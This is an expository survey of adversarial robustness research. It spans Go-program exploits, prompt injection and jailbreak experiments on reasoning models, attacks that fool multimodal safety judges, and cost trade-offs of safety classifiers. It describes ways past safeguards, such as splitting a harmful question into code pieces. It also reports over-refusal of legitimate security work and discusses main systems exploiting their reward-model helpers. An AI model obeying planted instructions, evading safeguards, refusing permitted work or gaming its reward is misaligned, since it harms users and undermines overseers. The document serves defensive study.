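Wang and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Their first adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. It got KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under KataGo's scoring rules. They blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary against the protected version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new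 adversary also beat the unprotected KataGo, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

Even human amateurs beat this adversary at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from records of the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. KataGo had been available since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

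They also tested their attacks on older and newer versions of KataGo. An attack trained against an early version worked poorly on later ones, as the incompetence hypothesis predicts. But the attack that beat the latest version also worked poorly on the early one. KataGo seems to have lost some weaknesses and acquired others as it improved.

### What deeper search and three defences achieved

Search explores what could happen after each candidate move, and more of it helps KataGo avoid such blunders. The adversary, which used only 600 visits, won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, 82% when it used a million and 72% when it used 10 million. But at 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at that setting, so the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but KataGo still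 lost more often than it won.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began a mild form of adversarial training, starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions that occur during the attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

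Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of this defence and tried two others. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. In the second, they trained a new Go program built on a vision transformer, which reached roughly the level of top human players. This tested a suggestion from KataGo's developer that the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which might evaluate the safety of a group of stones using a local rule that fails for large groups. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

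| Defence | Visits per move by the defending program | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Training on positions from the attack, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on positions from the attack, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
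| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because more search makes an attack harder, but the nine rounds clearly helped. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had won nearly all its games against an undefended KataGo. But it won 81% at 512 visits, which is already more search than KataGo needs to be superhuman. Training it took less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, compared with 26% for the adversary from the last round.

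Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, differing in details such as its size and the stones inside it, which matter little to a human defender. The program learned to handle the variations it had trained on but didn't learn the general idea, which people can easily explain to a beginner. The adversary that won 91% of games exploited an unrelated weakness. KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions.

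The vision transformer also lost, so the convolutional network cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains against an opponent with its own strengths and habits has little incentive to explore unusual positions. If they are right, other AI systems trained on more varied material might not share the problem. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, KataGo is indisputably competent at ordinary Go, so the results refute the simplest version of the hypothesis.

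A robust Go program may still be possible. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computing against a defended KataGo than against an undefended one, so a lot more adversarial training might make attacks impractical. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. A way to find attacks with less computing would let a developer train against many more of them.

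### Larger language models without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether language models become harder to fool as they grow. They trained two families of models to classify texts: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. They then ran attacks that add a short string to a text and counted how many correct answers became wrong. They left out texts that a model had already got wrong, so the measure separates a lack of robustness from a lack of ability.

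Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. When models judged whether a film review was positive, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam.

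The clearest evidence against the hypothesis that models become harder to deceive on their own as they grow more capable comes from a simple task in which the model judges whether the first word of a text is longer than the second. The smallest Pythia model was at least 87.6% accurate on ordinary texts and the largest at least 96.0%, but the larger models were no harder to fool.

Howe and colleagues also measured how often Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests under attack, and found that larger models were consistently more robust. But these models had been through safety training, and the researchers think larger models learn more from each training example. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that size alone makes a model robust.

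Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most image experiments. Larger models didn't extend any initial lead in robustness.

Larger models were better at resisting an attack slightly different from the one in training. After training with the attacker's string at the end of the text, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, no model resisted it reliably.

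### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from computing

Attackers also benefit from more computing, so a model can become more robust against today's attacks and still be no safer in future. Howe and colleagues compared the two sides by asking how much computing an attacker needs to fool a spam classifier 2% of the time. Call this amount $A$, and the computing spent on adversarial training $D$. For a model of a given size, the relationship is roughly

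$$A \propto D^{s}$$

with $s$ below 1 at every size they tested. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, four times as much adversarial training would only double what the attacker has to spend. When both sides double their computing, the attack therefore succeeds more often. The exponent was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

Larger models took more computing to attack for a given amount of computing used in adversarial training, which shifted the balance towards the defender. If this continues, a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computing to attack than to defend. That is a reason for optimism, but it extrapolates from models with fewer than 12 billion weights. It also depends on developers continuing to train against attacks, so it doesn't suggest that ordinary progress will be enough.

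### More time to reason

Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether this makes models harder to deceive, using o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models from 2024. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect. Longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary answers, so any added robustness requires more time and computing rather than a loss of ordinary accuracy.

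In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem while ignoring a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Attackers who put in more effort succeeded more often, but for a given amount of effort, their success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. This was true even of some adaptive attacks, including one in which another language model had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. These results are the best evidence that more capable systems become harder to deceive on their own, because they cover adaptive attacks as well as fixed ones.

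The researchers also planted instructions in web pages, an attack called prompt injection. The model had to answer a factual question using a page that contained both the answer and instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". Planting more instructions made the attack more effective, but with enough reasoning its success rate fell to zero in most settings. The model had no safeguard beyond its usual training and the extra reasoning. An assistant that reads email and spends money faces harder cases, because a planted instruction may look like something its user would want.

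Human attackers were more successful. Forty people tried to get o1-preview to break its rules on sexual, illicit, extremist or self-harm content, without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at one level, when tried at others, succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

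Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs is a real improvement, but it does little to stop someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 22.6 chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. The success rate for a single attempt can therefore make a model seem much safer than it is.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in openly available models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They let each model reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. In one test, a document contained an instruction that the model had been told to ignore. QwQ-32B ignored it about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. When attackers tried to extract a secret from its instructions, it kept the secret about 60% of the time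 with the shortest reasoning and 80% with the longest. Both tests used prepared collections of attacks, so they don't measure how the models would do against attackers who adapted to them.

### Where longer reasoning does not help

Longer reasoning made little difference when the rules were ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues gave an attacking language model a harmful question and let it try any wording that might draw out relevant information. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned, often by removing the sign of harmful intent. They argue that many of these answers did not break the target's rules, since the same information can have legitimate uses. Wu and colleagues also found no clear gain from longer reasoning on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every length of reasoning.

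This fits Zaremba and colleagues' account of what reasoning can do. A model can respond safely only if it distinguishes its instructions from the material it is reading, someone has written suitable rules, and the model has access to those rules and applies them to the case at hand. Their experiments show that longer reasoning helps a model apply clear rules. It can't supply a missing rule or clarify an ambiguous one.

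Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and so become easier to fool, though it worked less well on o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in a typical case, at all but the lowest setting. In those long cases, the model appeared to be stuck in unproductive loops.

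If attackers can read the reasoning, making it longer can help them. Wu and colleagues note that if each token has at least a chance $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that this happens somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

$$1 - (1-p)^{L}$$

If the chance of a failure is 1 in 10,000 at each token, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In tests of one 14-billion-weight model, the share of cases in which its reasoning stayed free of a planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer.

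How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A planted instruction that appears in the reasoning does no harm if the model doesn't act on it, but a password that appears there is no longer secret. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial remedy, because some models use outside tools while they reason and can take a harmful action before their final answer.

### Altered images and AI judges

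In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain that the vision encoders in multimodal models often inherit the weaknesses of the image models they came from. Of the 65 studies whose experiments they compare in detail, 58 involve images or video.

Zaremba and colleagues tested an image-reading version of o1 on pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's chatbot Bard, changing each colour value by up to 16/255. Longer reasoning raised o1's accuracy on these pictures, but also on the unaltered originals. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* shows that o1's accuracy on the altered pictures remained far below its accuracy on the originals, even though nobody had designed the alterations to fool o1. It also shows that adversarially trained multimodal models were more robust.

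A deceptive input may do its damage before the reasoning begins. In another experiment in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, Anthropic's model Claude classified pictures from descriptions written by a version of LLaVA without robust training. Allowing Claude up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning did not make its answers more robust, presumably because the descriptions no longer contained the information it needed.

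In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined models that score pictures for quality or safety. With full access to each model, they altered 750 unsafe pictures within a budget of 8/255 to make LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B rate them as safe. The table gives average safety scores out of 100 for five ways of asking the model to judge. Lower scores are better because every picture was unsafe.

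| How the model judged | LLaVA, original | LLaVA, altered | Qwen, original | Qwen, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several overall questions, combined | 40.1 | 64.8 | 32.1 | 60.2 |
| One overall question | 62.3 | 83.4 | 46.5 | 86.2 |
| Safety rules split into conditions | 59.6 | 60.6 | 81.8 | 98.7 |
| Short scoring prompt | 78.1 | 80.3 | 27.9 | 83.3 |
| Detailed policy prompt | 71.3 | 77.2 | 11.2 | 54.9 |

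Qwen judged the original pictures better than LLaVA did with four of the five methods. Under attack, its lead shrank in all four and disappeared in two. With the short scoring prompt, LLaVA was so poor at recognising unsafe pictures that the attack hardly changed its score, while Qwen fell from a much better score to about the same level. In that case, greater competence widened the gap between ordinary and worst-case performance because it improved only the ordinary score.

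Simple defences worked until the attacker took them into account. In a test of image quality, the attack raised Qwen's average score from 75.4 to 89.0. Randomly cropping each picture before the model saw it lowered the score to 79.9. When the researchers designed the attack with this kind of processing in mind, the score after cropping was 87.8.

The attack also carried over to a larger model, though less strongly. Pictures altered to fool the 7-billion-weight Qwen raised its quality scores by 8.7 to 14.3 points, depending on the method, and those of a 32-billion-weight version by 3.6 to 11.4. On GPT-5, the same pictures raised scores by at most 0.7 points. That effect is too small to support Wang and colleagues' claim of a successful attack on a commercial model, since random noise alone had raised one score from the smaller Qwen model by 0.8 points.

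GPT-5 may be more robust than the open models, or the attack may work better on Qwen and related models. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers did not design the alterations for GPT-5. An attacker with access to its weights, or with enough queries, might succeed much more often.

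## When fewer exploited errors are worth more ordinary ones

Since ordinary progress in AI doesn't reliably make systems hard to deceive, developers must decide whether robust training is worth the loss of accuracy. The answer depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage exploited and ordinary errors each do.

### The break-even point

Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, $c_o$ the cost of an ordinary error and $c_e$ the cost of an exploited one. A model with clean accuracy $A$ and robust accuracy $R$ then has an average cost per input of

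$$(1-p)(1-A)\,c_o + p\,(1-R)\,c_e$$

Replacing a standard model ($A_s$, $R_s$) with a robust one ($A_r$, $R_r$) adds ordinary errors that cost $(1-p)(A_s - A_r)\,c_o$ per input. It prevents exploited errors that would have cost $p\,(R_r - R_s)\,c_e$. These amounts are equal when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{(A_s - A_r)\,c_o}{(R_r - R_s)\,c_e}$$

The left-hand side is the odds that an input is an attack. If those odds are higher than the right-hand side, the robust model's errors do less harm overall.

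Robust training lowered the clean accuracy of Waseda and colleagues' ResNet-18 by 11.72 points and raised its accuracy under attack from zero to 50.04%. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, robust training breaks even when the ratio of attacked to clean inputs is 11.72/50.04, or 0.234, which means 19% of inputs are attacks. The table also compares the most robust model that Bunzel lists for each ℓ∞ benchmark with the best standard model, on the assumption that every attack on a standard model succeeds.

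| Robust model | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Break-even share of attacks, equal costs | Break-even share, exploited errors 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 11.72 points | 50.04 points | 19.0% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 5.90 points | 75.28 points | 7.3% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-100, most robust | 20.95 points | 44.78 points | 31.9% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet, most robust | 12.20 points | 62.12 points | 16.4% | 0.20% |

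If exploited and ordinary errors do equal harm, robust training is worthwhile only for a system under constant attack. If an exploited error does 100 times as much harm, the best CIFAR-10 model is worthwhile when more than about one input in 1,300 is an attack. Whether robust training is worthwhile therefore depends far more on the ratio of harms than on the differences between models.

The break-even point also depends on which standard model a company would otherwise use. If that is an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, with 96.0% clean accuracy, switching to the most robust CIFAR-10 model loses only 2.4 points, so the company breaks even when 3.1% of inputs are attacks, instead of 7.3%. Bunzel notes that a loss of two points may be acceptable in exchange for robustness, while a loss of ten may make a model unusable.

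A developer can also use the formula to decide how much robustness to aim for. In the TRADES experiments of Zhang and colleagues, raising the weight β from 0.4 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 0.90 points and raised robust accuracy by 3.18. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowered clean accuracy by another 1.79 points and raised robust accuracy by another 3.54. If errors on attacks and on ordinary inputs are equally harmful, the first increase is worthwhile when more than 22% of inputs are attacks, and the second when more than 34% are. A developer who expects 30% of inputs to be attacks would therefore stop at 1.

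### Adding the cost of training

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, recommend against robust models for most companies. Their calculation uses only the standard model's accuracy $A$ and the accuracy $z$ that robust training gives up. They assume that every attack on the standard model succeeds and every attack on the robust model fails. In their equation, a failed attack leaves the robust model with its ordinary accuracy, $A - z$. If both kinds of error cost the same, the break-even condition is

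$$pA = z$$

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, robust training is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by at most 0.95 points, to 94.05%.

This condition overstates the case for robust models because it ignores the accuracy they lose under attack. Counting that loss raises the break-even share from 12.4% to 19% for the ResNet-18 and from 5.9% to 7.3% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

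Raff and colleagues then add a premium $D_R$ for the extra cost of robust training. Robust training is now worthwhile only if an error costs at least

$$c = \frac{D_R}{pA - z}$$

(The equation just before this in the paper has a sign error, but the result is right.) The other costs are averages per prediction, so $D_R$ must be too. Suppose robust training costs an extra $50,000 and the model makes 10 million predictions in its lifetime. The extra cost is then half a cent per prediction. If $A$ is 95%, $z$ is one point and 2% of inputs are attacks, an error has to cost at least 56 cents for robust training to break even. If only 1% are attacks, $pA - z$ is negative and robust training loses money however much an error costs.

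Two of their supporting claims are doubtful. They write that robust training takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, but with the usual ten-step attack it takes only about eight to eleven times as much. They also write that robustness helps most when the standard model is least accurate. Their own condition implies the opposite, because a more accurate model has more right answers for an attacker to overturn.

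Their main argument, which doesn't depend on either claim, is that an attack that is very rare and no more harmful than an ordinary mistake is a poor reason to accept more ordinary mistakes. They acknowledge that the harms are often unequal. If a bank wrongly approves an ordinary loan, the borrower may repay it voluntarily or be made to by a court, while a fraudster may have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate.

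### Protections other than robust training

A company can also make attacks rarer, which lowers $p$ without changing the model's accuracy. Raff and colleagues suggest several ways to do this:

- Require a credit card, an access key or some other registration before anyone can use the model, so that attacking it takes more effort or carries more risk.
- Add hand-written rules that are hard to get around.
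- Retrain the model regularly, for example every quarter, so that an attack built for the old version may stop working.
- Pick predictions at random and have people check them carefully, which puts a statistical limit on how common attacks can be.

These measures also create more work for staff and more inconvenience for users. Random checks are especially useful because they help estimate $p$ for the break-even formula. If a company checks 3,000 random predictions and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that attacks made up less than about 0.1% of inputs. Getting below the 0.08% in the table would take about 3,800 checks, again with no attacks found. This works only if the people checking can recognise an attack, and it covers only the period they sampled.

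Raff and colleagues examined eight reported cases, most of them from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million through false invoices. A more robust face model might have helped, but registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have been more reliable. In another, researchers printed a distorted pattern to wear on a hat so that facial recognition would fail, but a guard would notice the hat.

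Robust training was one of the few workable remedies in only one case, that of an antivirus program made by Cylance. The program kept a list of text fragments typical of harmless software, and adding those fragments to malware got it past the detector. Anyone could buy the product and take it apart, so the company couldn't restrict access or hide how the detector worked.

Raff and colleagues think robust training is most worthwhile for governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other companies' products. They expect the need to grow, because once a company has fixed its ordinary security problems, attacking the model may become the easiest way in. Their belief that attacks are rare is based partly on a lack of documented cases. This is weak evidence, since victims may not notice an attack or may keep quiet about it.

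### Attackers who adapt and repeat themselves

The formula treats $p$ as fixed, but attackers choose their targets. A standard model that fails every time may attract more of them, and some may give up on a robust model because each success takes more attempts. If so, comparing both models at the same $p$ undervalues robustness. Other attackers will keep trying. If their attempts are independent, ten different pictures give them about a 94% chance of getting at least one past the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

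Attackers also change their methods. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes people getting past an earlier safeguard on Anthropic's language models by splitting a harmful question across several pieces of code and having the model reassemble it. A company that measures robust accuracy once and keeps using that figure will probably overestimate its protection.

Some real attacks may fall outside the perturbation budget. If the robust model does no better than the standard one on those attacks, only the attacks within the budget count towards the gain. The break-even share for the most robust CIFAR-10 model then rises from 7.3% to 13.5% if half of attacks stay within the budget, and to 44% if a tenth do.

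Real attacks may also be weaker than benchmark attacks. Raff and colleagues cite tests in realistic conditions where attackers with incomplete knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. If attacks overturned a third of the standard model's correct answers and none of the robust model's, the same CIFAR-10 model would break even when about 18% of inputs were attacks.

One working exploit can also be repeated many times, whereas ordinary errors tend to be scattered. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone publishes an exploit this year, and that it would account for 1% of the year's inputs. The expected share of inputs that are attacks is then 0.1%, which is above the 0.08% in the table, although the most likely outcome is no attacks. A company that estimates $p$ from a year without attacks would miss this risk. Thousands of simultaneous failures may also do more damage than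 the same number spread over several years, in which case a fixed cost per error would understate the damage.

### Opponents who want something in particular

Adversarial training assumes that an attacker benefits from any wrong answer. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, argue that most opponents want something more specific. A seller might want a product to look more expensive but never cheaper, and someone tampering with road signs gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from swapping two signs that hardly affect traffic. They give each opponent a utility function $u(y, y')$, the benefit of having an input with the true label $y$ classified as $y'$. The opponent picks the change

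$$\delta_u = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} u\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The usual attacker assigns a utility of 1 to every wrong label. If an attacker values only some wrong labels, the model can concentrate its defences on those. Ehrenberg and colleagues call this strategic training. It works like adversarial training, except that the training attacks target only the labels the attacker wants.

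In one test on CIFAR-10, the opponent benefited only from making an animal look like a vehicle or a vehicle look like an animal. The table gives results for a ResNet-18.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against this opponent | Accuracy against any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Strategic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |

Against this opponent, strategic training was better than adversarial training on both measures. If exploited and ordinary errors are equally bad, it is worth using when more than 9.8% of inputs are attacks, compared with 16.5% for adversarial training. The advantage was smaller when the opponent wanted the model to confuse one animal with another or one vehicle with another. Ordinary attacks already tend to cause that kind of error, so adversarial training was defending against roughly the right errors.

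Strategic training can backfire if the developer is wrong about what attackers want. Against attackers who accept any wrong label, the strategically trained network was 12.1 points less accurate than the adversarially trained one. If exploited and ordinary errors are equally harmful, the strategically trained network's higher accuracy on clean inputs outweighs this loss until attacks reach 30% of inputs. If exploited errors are 100 times as harmful, that threshold falls to 0.44%.

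Ehrenberg and colleagues also trained networks against opponents who wanted one particular wrong label for each class. In case they had guessed the opponent's aims wrongly, they mixed in attacks from other opponents of the same type. This helped, but adversarial training still did better against the worst of those opponents. Knowing the attacker's aims is therefore most useful when those aims follow from the task, as the seller's do, and the attacker can't easily switch to others.

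### Refused requests and computing power

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they try to stop people from getting dangerous information. The ordinary error is refusing a harmless request, and the exploited error is answering a harmful one after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic checks users' requests and the main model's answers with constitutional classifiers, helper systems trained on artificial conversations that are generated from written rules about what to allow.

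*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that version lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. With these figures, the formula shows that the classifiers break even when 0.46% of requests are attacks, if both errors are equally harmful. If a successful jailbreak is 1,000 times as harmful as a refusal, the classifiers reduce the total harm from errors when more than about one request in 215,000 is an attack.

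That leaves out the extra computing, which the company pays for on every request. If answering a request costs one cent, the classifiers add 0.24 cents. The refusals cost the company more than the extra computing only if each refusal costs it more than 62 cents.

Anthropic's 2026 version is much cheaper to run. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, checks every conversation. It sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, which looks at questions and answers together. Because the probe's suspicions lead to a second check and not straight to a refusal, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

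| Classifier system | Computing added, relative to the older system | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks of questions and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to computing and cut refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The saving in computing is large, but the fall in refusals is less certain, because the older system refused only 0.073% of requests in the newer comparison, which would make the reduction about a third. The 0.05% was measured over a month when the final system ran on real traffic without blocking anything.

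Even so, these losses are far smaller than those of robust image classifiers. This is probably in part because the safety classifiers screen for a narrow subject, weapons of mass destruction, and most requests have nothing to do with it. They also leave the main model's answers unchanged except when blocking them.

The average refusal rate can be much lower than the rate for users whose legitimate work involves attacks. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) examined 2,390 real exchanges from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but 12.2% were refused outright. The rate was 43.8% for making systems more secure, 34.3% for analysing malware, and zero for reading system logs. Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even when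 the student explained the purpose.

Anthropic accepted a larger loss for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model it released in 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, with a much wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. According to an early Anthropic figure reported by Tech Jacks Solutions, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests, since one session can contain many requests.

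The effect is much larger on some subjects. *GPQA Diamond*, a test of graduate-level science, includes biology and chemistry questions that may resemble dangerous requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that safeguards cut Fable 5's score on the test from 93.18% to 55.56%. This hurts scientists who ask similar questions, but the lower score is weak evidence of what the model knows.

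The company can also make each false alarm less harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that blocked requests go to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, instead of being refused. This lowers $c_o$, so the company can use a wider margin for the same risk of attack. Rerouting helps most when the weaker model's answer is nearly as good.

### A spam filter, a medical scanner and a web-browsing agent

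Suppose robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by two percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by 50 points in each of three systems. If exploited and ordinary errors are equally harmful, robust training breaks even when 3.8% of inputs are attacks. The levels of harm and shares of attacks below are illustrative, but the systems differ so much that rough values are enough to separate them.

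A spam filter constantly faces attackers, because every spammer wants a message to get through. But losing a genuine email is usually worse than seeing an unwanted one. If it is ten times as bad, the break-even share of attacks rises to 29%. Spam may well make up more than that share of email, but only messages designed to fool the filter should count as attacks, and much spam isn't. The filter is also rarely the only defence. Raff and colleagues describe a case in which researchers built a copy of a commercial filter from information it left in emails. They used the copy to design messages that got past the filter, but other parts of the detection system still worked. A company should therefore use robust training only if the resulting filter loses very few genuine messages.

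A wrong answer from a program that looks for cancer in hospital scans can be disastrous whether or not someone caused it deliberately, so it is reasonable to assume that both kinds of error are equally harmful. Robust training would then be worthwhile only if more than one scan in 26 were an attack, which is very unlikely when scans go straight from the hospital's machine to its own software. Raff and colleagues point out that someone who can secretly alter a scan could more easily alter the patient's record. Hospitals would do better to protect their networks and keep the accuracy that robust training would sacrifice. This would change if clinics sent scans to an insurer's model and were paid more for some diagnoses than for others, because the clinics would then have a reason to alter the scans.

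A web-browsing agent reads pages written by strangers and can act on them, for example by making purchases or sending messages. An ordinary error might mean abandoning a task that the user then has to finish by hand, while an exploited one could empty an account. If the exploited error does 1,000 times as much harm, the break-even share is 0.004%, or one page in 25,000. A single planted instruction can reach every agent that visits the page, so robust training looks worthwhile even if attacks are rare. The agent's developer can also make exploited errors less harmful by limiting what the agent can spend and having it ask the user before each payment. If those limits reduced the harm to ten times that of an ordinary error, the break-even share would rise to 0.4%, or one page in 250.

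## Arguments over making advanced AI systems hard to deceive

Many plans for making advanced AI safe use one AI system to train or check another, and this training can itself produce attacks. The break-even calculation leaves these out because it considers only attacks by outsiders on a finished system. Gleave and McLean's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR AI, calls the AI that acts in the world the main system and the AIs used to train, score or check it helper systems. It argues that helpers will be as easy to fool as other AI systems, and that a main system trained to get high scores from a helper may learn to exploit the helper's mistakes instead of doing what people want.

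### How training attacks a helper

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If some kind of nonsense also scores highly, training pushes the language model towards it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a model's mistakes in a similar way, but it changes an image's pixels instead of the language model's weights.

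A reward model can therefore do well in ordinary tests and still be unsafe to train against, because training finds rare mistakes that random checks miss, even when nobody intends an attack. Gleave and McLean note that the programs that find adversarial inputs are often much simpler than the networks they fool, so even a crude main system could exploit its helper. They cite language reward models that gave high scores to gibberish. People can be fooled too. In one case, training produced behaviour that only looked like grasping an object.

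The essay rates the risk for several kinds of helper. The ratings are the writers' own judgements, not measurements.

| How developers use the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debates between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
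| Repeated imitation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. It gets the same rating as RLHF because the main system again earns its reward by satisfying the helper. A system trained to imitate people gains nothing by fooling anyone, but it also won't become much better than the people it copies. Amplification tries to get past that limit by having an imitator give parts of a hard question to copies of itself, then training a new system to imitate the combined result. The imitator has an incentive to avoid questions that would make its copies fail, though one bad answer could still spread to the rest.

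Auditing tools look safest because developers don't train the main system on their results, but repeated audits give an unsafe system more chances to pass by mistake. A company is unlikely to discard an expensive system after one failed audit and will probably change the training and try again. If each unsafe version had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions passed.

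Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust training partly because they expect attacks to be rare. That reasoning doesn't apply to a reward model, because training keeps pushing the main system toward answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Outsiders could also turn a well-meaning main system against the people it serves. A hostile state might use its own AI to find inputs that trick the system, or a harmful AI might find them on its own. Gleave and McLean worry less about this than about helpers, because a capable, well-meaning system might be able to repair its own weaknesses. If it can't, fear of retaliation might deter attacks, as it does with nuclear weapons. They consider such deterrence unstable, partly because cyberattacks are harder to trace than missile launches.

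### The robustness tax

Gleave and McLean call the ordinary performance that developers give up for robustness a "robustness tax". It can be expressed as the time by which robust models lag behind standard ones. DensePure, a leading defence in 2022, had 84% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, which standard models had reached four years earlier. A developer could absorb the loss by building a system more capable than its job requires and giving up some of the extra capability for robustness. But a competitor who didn't make this trade would have the more capable system, so the most capable AI at any given time may be especially likely to be vulnerable.

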